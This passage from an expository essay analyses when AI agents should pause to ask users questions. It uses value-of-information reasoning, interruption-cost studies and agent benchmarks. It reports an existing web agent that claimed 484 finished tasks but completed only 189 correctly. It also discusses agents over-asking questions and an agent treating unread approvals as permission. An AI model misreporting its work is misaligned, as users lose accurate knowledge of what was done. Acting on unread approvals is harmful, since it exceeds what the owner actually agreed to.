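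The evidence on wasted work is more consistent. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions an agent took before the message arrived that it did not take in a fully informed run. In TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from 0% when the message came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. Over the same range, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9% on MCP-Atlas, and the count rose from 0.7 actions to 10.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because an agent that explores a database without knowing which table it needs may still learn something useful. But a late answer can waste a lot of work even when the agent eventually succeeds.

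Gulati and colleagues also found that different models succeeded on much the same tasks and with much the same message times, especially in TheAgentCompany. They take this as evidence that the effect of timing depends mainly on the task. But the similarity could be largely due to task difficulty, since models that all fail the same hard tasks will have similar results whether or not timing matters. TheAgentCompany is also the test in which timing made the least difference.

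### When models choose the moment themselves

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions. Each model ran 100 sessions across seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

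Gulati and colleagues call these sessions unscripted, but they warned the models in the instructions that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. The results therefore show how models behave after a strong hint. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, which does not seem excessive given that hint and the fact that every task was missing something, although Gulati and colleagues label it an "over-clarifier".

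They also conclude that no model asked at the best time. For goals, they put the best time in the first 10% of the run, which fits the results on MCP-Atlas. But the sessions took place in TheAgentCompany, where learning the goal at 10% was no better than learning it at 90%. The models may well ask too late in general, but we can't tell from these sessions how much that reduces their success.

Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that Claude may have asked better questions, but note that other differences between the models could explain the gap. Their suggestion is less likely because the simulated user was set up to supply the missing information in reply to any question, whether vague or precise.

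### Answers that do not exist yet

Gulati and colleagues explain the falling value of information with a simple bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t)).

VoI(t) is the value of learning the missing information at time t, and C(t) is the commitment, defined as the share of the actions so far that depend on that information. The reasoning is that the agent can't undo those actions, so if 60% of its work depends on the missing goal, at most 40% of the original value is left.

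This bound is too strict for work that the agent can redo. Suppose the sales agent has written one page, and the page is about discounts. Its commitment is 100%, so the bound implies that learning that the owner wants advertising is worthless, yet the agent would lose only that page. The value of learning the goal depends on how much of the possible gain is out of reach, which depends on the amount of work, the time left and whether the agent can reverse the work. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at 90% still gave roughly two thirds of the gain from having it at the start, perhaps because a model can edit code it has already written.

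The bound also assumes that the answer exists from the start. That was true in the experiments, because the researchers removed parts of complete instructions. It is true of an unstated preference too, such as the owner's 30% minimum margin.

A question about a triggered preference has no answer at time 0, so asking it then is worth 0. According to the bound, asking at any later time would also be worth 0. But in the earlier example, showing the owner the competitor and then asking was worth 4 before subtracting the pause cost.

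For a triggered preference, the clock has to start when the user sees the result. Call that time t₀, and let L(t) be the share of the possible gain that the agent's work has put out of reach by time t. A more suitable bound is then

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(t₀) · (1 − L(t)), for t no earlier than t₀.

The value of asking is 0 at first, jumps when the owner learns about the competitor, and falls as the agent does work it can't undo. If the agent has already sent discount codes to enough customers to lose half the possible gain, an answer is worth at most 2.

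This limits the usefulness of Gulati and colleagues' advice that agents should confirm the goal within their first few actions. An agent that follows this advice can learn the owner's minimum margin and deadline on the first morning, but it still has to check with the owner again when it finds the competitor, before it sends the first discount code.

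## What a pause costs the user

In the examples so far, we have mostly subtracted 1 for a pause. Part of that 1 is the time the web shop owner spends reading and answering the agent's message. The owner then has to get back to whatever they were doing before. If they are away when the message arrives, they may also get the finished plan later. Every request can also make them less attentive to the next one.

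The pause rule compares the pause cost with the value of information, so both need the same unit. One way to get there is to ask how much of their own time the owner would give up to have the right plan instead of the wrong one. Suppose the answer is 200 minutes. The right plan is worth 10, so a minute of the owner's time is worth 0.05. Suppose the owner would also give up one minute to have the plan 20 minutes sooner, which makes a minute of delay worth 0.0025. With invented times, the first three parts of a pause come to 1:

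| Part | How to measure it | Example | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Time from opening the message to sending the reply | 5 minutes | 0.25 |
| Recovering other work | Extra time the interrupted work takes, compared with the same work left alone | 10 minutes | 0.50 |
| Waiting | How much later the user gets a result they can use | 100 minutes | 0.25 |

Declining attention is harder to measure because a pause can make users review later requests less carefully. A researcher could include a few deliberately wrong proposals among an agent's requests and check whether users catch fewer of them as the requests accumulate. Annoyance and stress can't be timed, but researchers can ask users how many minutes of extra work they would accept to avoid them.

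The agent's idle time is a poor measure of how long a pause delays the user. Suppose the agent asks about discounts at six in the evening, the owner replies at eight the next morning, and the plan then takes six hours to write. The agent has been idle for 14 hours. But if it had pressed ahead, the plan would have been ready at midnight and the owner would have read it at eight, so the pause delays the owner by only six hours. That delay subtracts 0.9, and answering and recovery bring the total to 1.65. The value of information is 2, so the pause is still worthwhile, but only just.

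### Getting back to other work

The agent can see when the owner replies, but not how long the owner then takes to return to the bookkeeping. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, measured this kind of delay by logging the computers of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks, which recorded 2,267 hours of activity. If someone switched to their email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers assumed the alert was the reason. People switched that fast for 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant messages.

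After an email alert, people took about nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left, and in the meantime they also opened, wrote and sent other mail. Those who had responded to the alert at once then took another sixteen and a half minutes to get back to where they had left off. For instant messages, these two times were 8 and 11 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people stayed away from the window they had been using for more than two hours.

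Subtracting 1.3 on the owner's scale, as the 26 minutes for an email would imply, is probably too much. The averages include a few very long absences, and the study has no comparison with people who received no alert. The people in the study switched programs after less than a minute on average, so some of them would have left their task even without an alert.

Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned sooner to windows that were still mostly visible than to windows hidden behind others. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on displays for voice conversations, summarizes the usual explanation, that a suspended goal fades from memory while attention is elsewhere and cues in the surroundings help bring it back. A warning before the interruption also helps people resume faster. An agent could therefore warn the owner about ten minutes before it needs a decision on prices, and should avoid covering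 the bookkeeping with a full-screen report.

The timing of an interruption also matters, at least for how people feel about it. For *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that most people recognized, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst would be in the middle of a step. Then 16 students edited texts, summarized video clips and searched for publications. During each task, a full-screen window appeared at the predicted best or worst moment, at a random moment, or not at all. It showed the first paragraph of a news story, and the student had to pick a suitable title from three.

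Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best ones, and frustration was 49% higher. (Elsewhere, the paper reports the 56% as a reduction from worst to best, which would be a larger difference.) The best moments also scored better than random ones, but of these ratings, only time pressure showed a statistically significant difference. The moment had no significant effect on how long the task took or how quickly students brought its window back. Students in a one-hour session had no inbox to distract them, which may explain why they didn't show the long absences seen at Microsoft.

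Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interruptions can make people faster. They asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a personnel manager who had returned from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged with questions roughly every two minutes. In one batch the questions were about personnel matters, and in the other they were about something else, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

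| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (out of 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (out of 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (out of 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The number of errors and the politeness of the emails hardly changed. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this causes them more stress. The times in the table exclude the interruptions themselves, so participants may still have finished later overall. By contrast, the working paper *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports longer task times and no effect on stress.

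An agent's pause may disrupt the person supervising it less or more than the lab interruptions did. The lab participants had to respond at once, whereas the owner can finish a paragraph first, which should make a pause milder. But a question about hot dogs takes a few seconds, while choosing between discounts and advertising may take more thought and push the bookkeeping further out of mind. A pause also isn't necessarily less stressful because it concerns the owner's own project. In Mark and colleagues' experiment, questions on the same topic as the emails were about as stressful as questions on a different one.

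### Waiting for an agent that may or may not ask

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Their waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes, and they found the length hard to predict. One said a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven of the twelve switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, which tended to feel like wasted time.

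The user can lose time even if the agent never pauses. Someone who leaves an agent running has to keep it in mind while working on something else, because it might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. The agent could remove some of this burden, without changing the number of pauses, by saying at the start when it expects to need the user, or that it won't need them for the next two hours.

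Pu and colleagues then built an optional side chat beside the agent's main conversation. It lists decisions the agent has made and directions the user might want to explore. Sixteen people used the agent with and without the side chat to prototype a web application and generate a video. With it, they spent less time away from the task, felt less scattered and noticed things they had forgotten to specify. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

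None of this measures how long people need to get back to other work after an agent has stopped them for a decision. *Souffleur* also reports no known study of how people resume a conversation with a voice agent. For now, estimates of recovery time have to come from studies of email and pop-up windows.

### The time it takes to check for mistakes

Zhou and colleagues worked out in more detail how much of the user's time such checks take. Their eight interviewees each supervised agents on five tasks, including booking a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. A common routine emerged:

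1. *Confirmation*: the user compares the latest screen with what they expected.
2. *Diagnosis*: if something is wrong, they go through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. *Correction*: they tell the agent how to fix it.
4. *Redo*: they wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

All 40 trials began with confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 went on to correction. In five trials, participants failed to find an error, in two cases because it was unclear what counted as one. For example, the agent had chosen a hotel that was slightly more expensive but closer to public transport.

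The model assumes that every step is either right or wrong, and that one wrong step spoils all the later ones. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected user time from there to the end of the task is then

T(i, j) = confirmation + P(no error) · T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [diagnosis + correction + redo + T\*(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. T\*(j) is the expected time from step j to the end with the best choice of later checks. Diagnosis means inspecting steps i + 1 to m, and redoing means repeating steps m to j. If p_k is the probability that the agent gets step k right, the probability that the first error is at m is p_{i+1} · … · p_{m−1} · (1 − p_m). A program can find the best schedule by starting at the last step and working backwards.

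In an invented example, an agent takes two steps of 10 minutes each and gets each one right 80% of the time. Confirming takes one minute, and so does inspecting a step. The totals here leave out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections, which are the same on average whether the user checks after each step or only at the end. Checking after each step adds an expected 8 minutes, and checking only at the end adds 9.7. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, checking only at the end is faster, adding 1.7 minutes instead of 2.5.

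Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, using a simulated agent with fixed speeds and planted errors. Each participant did all three kinds of task twice, once with checks at the points the model recommended and once with a check only at the end.

| Task | Steps | Each step right | Check at the end | Recommended checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 273 s | 225 s | 17% |
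| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 233 s | 216 s | 7% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 314 s | 265 s | 16% |

The recommended checks reduced the average time from about 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%. The saving was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but for late errors the extra checks made people 4.5% slower. Each intermediate confirmation took 38% less time than one at the end because there were fewer steps to look through. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

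The benefit will probably be smaller in practice, because the paired runs behind these figures all contained an error. At the accuracy rates in the table, about a third of real runs would contain none, and in those the extra checks only take time.

The second reason matters more for long tasks. Participants spent about 78% of the measured time waiting for the agent, with nothing else to do. The owner of the web shop does other work while the agent runs, so redoing a step takes little of their time, but every check interrupts that work. Suppose that in the two-step example the owner loses no time while the agent runs, and each check adds 8 minutes of getting back to other work. At the same 80% accuracy, checking after each step now takes 23 minutes of the owner's time and checking only at the end takes 14.2, so checking only at the end becomes the better schedule.

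The formula can handle this if someone puts in the right times. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that longer confirmations and quicker redoing both push the checks further apart. They also suggest updating each p_k as the agent succeeds or fails, so that checks become rarer once it has proved reliable. But the formula can't represent a pause for a triggered preference. When the owner learns about the competitor, there may be no wrong step to find, and they spend the time making up their mind.

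### How often agents ask in practice

People seem to loosen their supervision in much this way as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covered Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default requires users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

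Claude Code stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to collect diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Only 5% of their interruptions were to change the requirements partway through.

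A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions. It used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

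The study also measured how many actions the agent took per user message. One message typically led to about 5 actions for novices at the task and 12 for experts. The agent took about 8 actions per turn when users kept control of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions.

These rates don't show whether the pauses were well chosen, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Judging a pause requires knowing what the agent would have done without it and whether the user would have minded, but the logs contain only what happened. If a user replies "the first option is fine", the agent may have avoided a serious mistake or asked about something the user didn't care about. When an agent should have paused but didn't, the logs don't show the mistake unless the user complains, which also limits what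 an agent can learn from recorded interventions.

The rise with complexity is ambiguous for a similar reason. If the hardest tasks contain three times as many unclear points as the easiest, an agent that asks twice as many questions is asking about a smaller share of them. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret, because a user can make many planning decisions in the opening request, before the agent can pause. It also counts the choice of a file format and the choice of a business strategy as one decision each.

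Experts let their agents work longer between messages, and they succeed more often. In Anthropic's data, 15% of novice sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise. This doesn't show that longer stretches are better, because experts also give clearer instructions, so their agents may have less to ask about.

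### Approval without reading

Some users who answer every request have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue* and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

That figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Suppose users approve everything they don't read, and approve what they do read only if they want it. If they read every prompt and want 93% of the agent's proposals, they will approve 93%. If they read half the prompts and want only 86% of the proposals, they will also approve 93% (0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5). Telling these cases apart requires knowing how users respond to proposals they should reject.

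A pause takes less of the user's time if they approve the request without reading it, but it also has no benefit. In the earlier example, the agent is 80% sure that the owner wants discounts, and an answer from the owner is worth 2. Suppose the agent asks the owner to approve the discount plan. The pause subtracts 1 if the owner reads the message and, say, 0.2 if they approve it without reading. An unread approval is worth 0, because the agent follows the plan it would have chosen anyway.

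| Share of requests the owner reads | Value of information | Pause cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

An agent that estimates the pause cost from reply times can go badly wrong here. When the owner starts answering within seconds, the agent lowers its estimate to 0.28. If it still assumes that the owner reads everything, it puts the value of information at 2 and the gain from a pause at 1.72, although the pause is slightly harmful. The agent then asks more often, which leads the owner to read even less.

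This also lets us estimate the loss from declining attention. Suppose one needless request makes the owner 1 percentage point less likely to read each of the next 20. In the table, a request the owner reads has a net value of 1 and one they click away has a net value of −0.2, a difference of 1.2. The needless request therefore reduces the expected value by 20 × 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.24, in addition to the loss from the pause itself. The loss is much larger if one of those 20 requests concerns a contract the shop can't get out of.

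Unread approvals can also mislead the agent. If the owner reads half the requests and approves the rest unread, they will approve the discount plan with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the approval should raise the agent's belief that they want discounts from 80% to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 89%. An agent that assumes the owner read the message will raise it to 100%. It may then skip a later check and send the discount codes, believing it has permission. In that case the pause has left the owner worse off than if the agent had pressed ahead and stayed uncertain.

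### Differences between users

Some users may welcome a pause that others find a nuisance. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 7 of the 48 participants preferred a single check at the end. Using personality questionnaires, Mark and colleagues found that participants who were more open to new experiences or had a stronger need for structure got through the interrupted emails faster. Together, the two traits explained about 14% of the variation in speed, so an agent could not predict much from them.

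In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can infer such differences from a user's behaviour. They defined 31 preference settings covering 14 attributes, such as how often the user wants to confirm things, the pace of the conversation and how the agent should handle errors. A language model played a user with one of these settings and showed the preference only indirectly. For instance, a user who likes a fast pace might put the whole task into one short message.

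Four models attempted 283 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent saw a sample of an earlier conversation that hinted at the user's preferences and was told to infer them. In the other, it had only general instructions. Language models then rated the conversations from 1 to 5. The average score for matching the user's preferred way of interacting was 18.5% higher with the sample (3.88 versus 3.28). Scores for the user's experience, such as the timing of the agent's initiatives and the mental load on the user, were 7.6% higher on average. The gain in matching preferences ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash.

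The agents in the first condition received both the sample and the instruction to adapt, so some of the gain may come from the instruction. The same four models took the test and judged the results. Five volunteers also rated 20 of the conversations, and their scores correlated moderately to strongly with the models' (0.52 to 0.78, depending on the aspect). Since Li and colleagues assigned the preferences themselves, the test can't measure how many real users want frequent confirmations, or how much a pause inconveniences those who don't.

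An agent could ask users how often they want to hear from it, but their answers may reflect both how much interruptions bother them and how likely they think the agent is to make mistakes. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants wanted frequent checks for planning a trip and only a final check for filling a grocery cart. Many others also considered the shopping task trivial, although agents often failed at it, and they were frustrated by the errors. Users know better than the agent how much an interruption bothers them, but they may know less about how likely the agent is to get something wrong. A request for fewer pauses should therefore raise the agent's estimate of how much pauses bother the user without changing its estimate of its own reliability.

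## What to show and ask during a pause

A pause takes up the owner's time whether or not the question is useful. Suppose the web shop agent has found the competitor and can ask one question before it writes the plan. It could ask which of the shop's four product lines matters most to the owner, or whether the owner wants discounts or advertising. The competitor undercuts all four lines, so the answer to the first question wouldn't change the plan.

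Information gain nevertheless favours the question about product lines. Researchers usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*,

H(b) = −Σ b(g) · log₂ b(g), added up over all the possible goals.

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the reply. If all four product lines are equally likely, and the agent is 80% sure that the owner wants discounts, the two measures rank the questions in opposite order:

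| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Which product line matters most? | 2 bits | 0 |
| Discounts or advertising? | 0.72 bits | 2 |

The 2 in the last row comes from the earlier scoring, which gives 10 for the right plan and 0 for the wrong one. An agent that maximizes information gain would ask about product lines and then write the same discount plan it would have written without asking.

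The two measures are equal when the agent only has to state a probability for each goal and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best expected score is then −H(b), so the value of a question is exactly its information gain. Guessing games are close to this case, but writing a sales plan isn't, because many different goals lead to the same plan.

### Scoring questions in working agents

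Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. They used τ-Bench, a test in which agents handle requests from retail and airline customers, and made the requests vague. After each step by the agent, the small model can ask the simulated customer something or stay silent. Its reward for a question is

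R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

G is the text of the customer's true goal, L is its length, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. P is the probability that the small model assigns to the text. A question earns a reward if its answer makes the true goal easier to predict, and asking no question earns 0.

Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with a trained questioner, which asked 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model several times larger, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the rate was 23.0%. The trained questioner's gain was small, at fewer than two extra successes per agent on the 115 retail tasks and fewer than three on the 50 airline tasks, but there was little to gain from asking. Even with complete instructions, one agent succeeded in only 18.0% of tasks, compared with 15.4%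 with vague requests and 17.8% with the trained questioner. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell.

The reward doesn't subtract anything for the user's time, so a question with any gain above zero scores higher than not asking. It also weights every part of the goal text equally. If the owner's goal mentions a favourite product line, learning it can score as high as learning whether to cut prices. Equal weighting probably does little harm in customer service, where most details of a goal, such as the order number or the flight date, change what the agent has to do.

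Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, score questions by their effect on the next action. Their agent has to call software tools and fill in the parameters of each call. It lists candidate calls, gives each a probability, and works out how much an answer would raise its chance of making the right call. They name this the *expected value of perfect information*. Suppose the web shop agent has to set up a discount and gives these probabilities to the four candidates:

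| | Coats | Boots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% off | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 20% off | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Without asking, the agent would choose 10% off coats and be right with probability 0.4. If it asks about the product, it will choose 10% off whichever product the owner names and be right with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks about the percentage, it will choose coats if the owner says 10% and boots if the owner says 20%, and be right with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Asking about the product raises the probability of being right by 0.3, and asking about the percentage raises it by 0.2, so the agent asks about the product.

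The agent calculates these probabilities by treating any value the user has specified as certain and giving each of the n possible values of an unspecified parameter a probability of 1/n. It subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for every earlier question about the same parameter, and acts once the best remaining score falls below a tenth of the probability of its best candidate. The first question about any parameter carries no penalty, so this rule prevents repetition but doesn't account for the owner's time. The score also treats every wrong call as equally bad, whether the agent misnames a file or sends a discount to ten thousand customers who shouldn't get it.

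Suri and colleagues compared methods on 716 tasks involving documents, cars, shares, travel and files. These are results with GPT-4o:

| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions, ambiguous requests | Questions, complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that may ask | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| Questions chosen by entropy | 45.6% | 3.42 | 2.94 |
| Agent told the tools' parameters | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
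| Suri and colleagues | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

The entropy method asked the most questions and gained little from them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two measures, because Suri and colleagues' agent also uses the tools' parameter lists, and most of its lead over the entropy method disappears when an ordinary agent gets those lists too. That their agent asked fewer questions is the more convincing result, though it still asked roughly one question per task when the request was already complete.

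### Choosing a set of options

An owner may find it easier to pick from a few concrete plans than to answer an open question. Suppose the agent gives discounts a probability of 0.6 and advertising 0.4, and has room to show two of these plans:

| Plan | Utility if the owner wants discounts | Utility if the owner wants advertising | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% discount | 10 | 0 | 6 |
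| 12% discount | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Advertising | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The two plans with the highest expected utility are both discounts. If the agent shows those and the owner gets the better one, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. The 15% discount and the advertising plan together are worth 10. The value of a set S as a recommendation is

EUS(S) = Σ b(g) · max U(g, x), where the maximum is over the plans x in S.

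This is the value of a menu from Kreps's theory, except that the agent now does the calculation for the user.

Showing a set is also a way of asking a question. After the owner picks a plan, the agent updates its belief and can write any plan it likes, including one it didn't show. One might expect a conflict between offering good plans and learning as much as possible. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under fairly general conditions there is none: the best set to recommend is also a best set to ask about. When users choose without error, the argument is as follows:

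1. Take any set as a question. For each option the user might pick, find the best plan given that pick.
2. Put those plans into a new set. A user who picks their favourite from the new set does at least as well, on average, as one who answers the old question and receives the agent's plan.
3. No set is therefore worth more as a question than the best set is worth as a recommendation.
4. A set is never worth less as a question than as a recommendation, because the agent can always deliver the plan the user picked. The best recommendation set must therefore be a best question too.

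Other sets may tie with it in theory. If the agent shows only the two discounts, an owner who wants advertising will pick 12% as the less bad option, and an agent that trusts this choice can infer that the owner wants advertising. But this requires the owner to choose correctly between options that differ by only one point. In the error model from the off-switch game, people pick the worse of two options with probability 1 / (1 + e^(γd)), where d is the difference in utility and γ measures how careful they are. With γ = 1, the owner picks the wrong discount 27% of the time, and asking the owner to choose between the two discounts is worth only 7.3. Asking the owner to choose between the 15% discount and advertising is still worth almost 10.

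*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), the longer version of the paper, analyzes what happens when users make errors. If users pick every wrong option with the same small probability, the result holds for sets of at most k options, because each added option gives users another chance to choose wrongly. Under the model with γ, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question, and errors lower a set's value as a recommendation by at most about 0.28/γ for two options and 0.46/γ for three.

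All these results are for an agent that plans only one question ahead. They also assume that the user has a fixed utility for every plan, although Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct preferences while choosing. The results imply that if users choose without error, the agent gains nothing by asking about imaginary plans, since a set of feasible ones does at least as well.

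Checking every possible set takes too long when there are many plans. The agent can instead build a set one plan at a time, always adding the plan that raises the set's value most. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), this method reaches at least 63% of the best possible value if users choose without error. In the example, it picks the 15% discount and then advertising, which is the best pair. Adding the 12% discount would not raise the set's value and would give the owner more to read, so the agent should stop at two plans.

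### Options that bring out a new preference

The calculation for sets, like the one for single questions, gives no value to a wish that isn't on the agent's list, such as longer free returns. To bring out such a wish, the agent needs a different way of choosing options.

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) presents a method for users who discover their preferences by looking at options. The program shows examples, the user criticizes them ("too far from the university"), and the program adds each criticism to its model of the user. In the paper's example, a student looking for housing has mentioned only low rent, but would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university. If the program asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say "apartment" just because apartments are more likely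 to be unfurnished. That answer leads the program away from the best place for her, an unfurnished studio five minutes from the university.

The program therefore shows suggestions as well as the best options for the preferences it knows. Suggestions are options that are not the best now but would probably become so if the user stated one more preference. The test for them is based on *dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. An option stops being dominated if it is better on the new preference than every option that dominates it, and no worse than any option it ties with.

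In the sales task, suppose the owner has asked only for a cheap response, and the agent has sketched five plans:

| Plan | Cost | Months to recover | Free returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small advertising campaign | €4,000 | 6 | 30 days |
| Larger advertising campaign | €5,000 | 6 | 30 days |
| Longer returns | €6,000 | 6 | One year |
| Discounts | €7,000 | 3 | 30 days |
| Discounts and longer returns | €12,000 | 3 | One year |

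If the owner cares only about cost, the small campaign is the best plan. The plan with longer returns could be a better choice if the owner also cared about returns, since both cheaper plans offer only 30 days. The discount plan could be better if the owner also cared about speed. The larger campaign wouldn't be better in either case, because the small one matches it on both returns and speed. Caring about just one of the two wouldn't justify the combined plan either, because a cheaper plan would match it on that one. The agent should therefore show the small campaign, longer returns and discounts.

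An owner who sees "free returns for a year, as the competitor offers" can form a triggered preference that no question on the first morning could have elicited. To include this option, the agent only had to notice from the competitor's website that a plan could change the returns policy; it didn't have to guess that the owner would want free returns. The table will still omit any feature that neither the agent nor the owner has noticed.

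The quickest version of the method counts, for each candidate, the other options that are at least as good on the stated preferences, and suggests the candidates with the lowest counts. Here it would suggest the larger campaign, which only one plan beats. Viappiani and colleagues also give a probabilistic version, which more precisely estimates each option's chance of escaping.

They tested suggestions with 40 people. Participants chose with the tool and then looked through all the options, and a choice counted as accurate if they kept it. Suggestions improved accuracy by up to 78% in relative terms, for about the same effort. The participants were choosing among existing items with known features, whereas the sales agent's costs and recovery times are forecasts. An attractive suggestion may also make users want something they didn't want before.

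### Noticing that there is a choice

An agent can only show options if it detects that the user has a choice to make. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a web agent for blind and low-vision people that looks for such choices as it works. The researchers first gave an existing agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week. It reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the user had left a preference open and the agent chose without asking. For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. In interviews, participants said that in 95% of the unclear cases they had never realized there were other options.

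At each step, Morae decides what to do in three stages:

1. It identifies the actions that are needed to reveal the user's options, such as sorting products by price, and carries those out first.
2. It writes questions to itself, such as whether several items fit the request or whether the request leaves something out, and answers them from the current page and its earlier actions. It also checks whether it has collected enough detail for the user to choose.
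3. If there is an open choice and enough detail, it pauses. If detail is missing, it collects more. If there is no open choice, it carries on.

During a pause, Morae describes the differences between the options and builds a small form, with buttons or text fields that work with a screen reader. The second stage prevents the common mistake of asking "Which flavour?" before knowing what flavours the shop has. Morae lets the model dismiss one of its own questions as unimportant, but it doesn't otherwise estimate how much the choice matters to the user or the downsides of pausing.

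Peng and colleagues tested the pauses on 256 tasks, half of which needed one. The agent had to stop at exactly the step the researchers had marked. In the table, *precision* is the share of the agent's pauses that were correct, and *recall* is the share of necessary pauses that it made.

| Method | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when preferences are unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
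| Self-questions written once, at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| New self-questions at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Morae found more of the necessary pauses when it wrote new questions at every step than when it wrote them once at the start, presumably because many choices appear only when the agent reaches the right page. Its precision nearly doubled when it also planned which actions to do first. Still, about four in ten of its pauses were wrong or too early, and it did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause. Its overall success rate was only 2.1 percentage points higher than Operator's.

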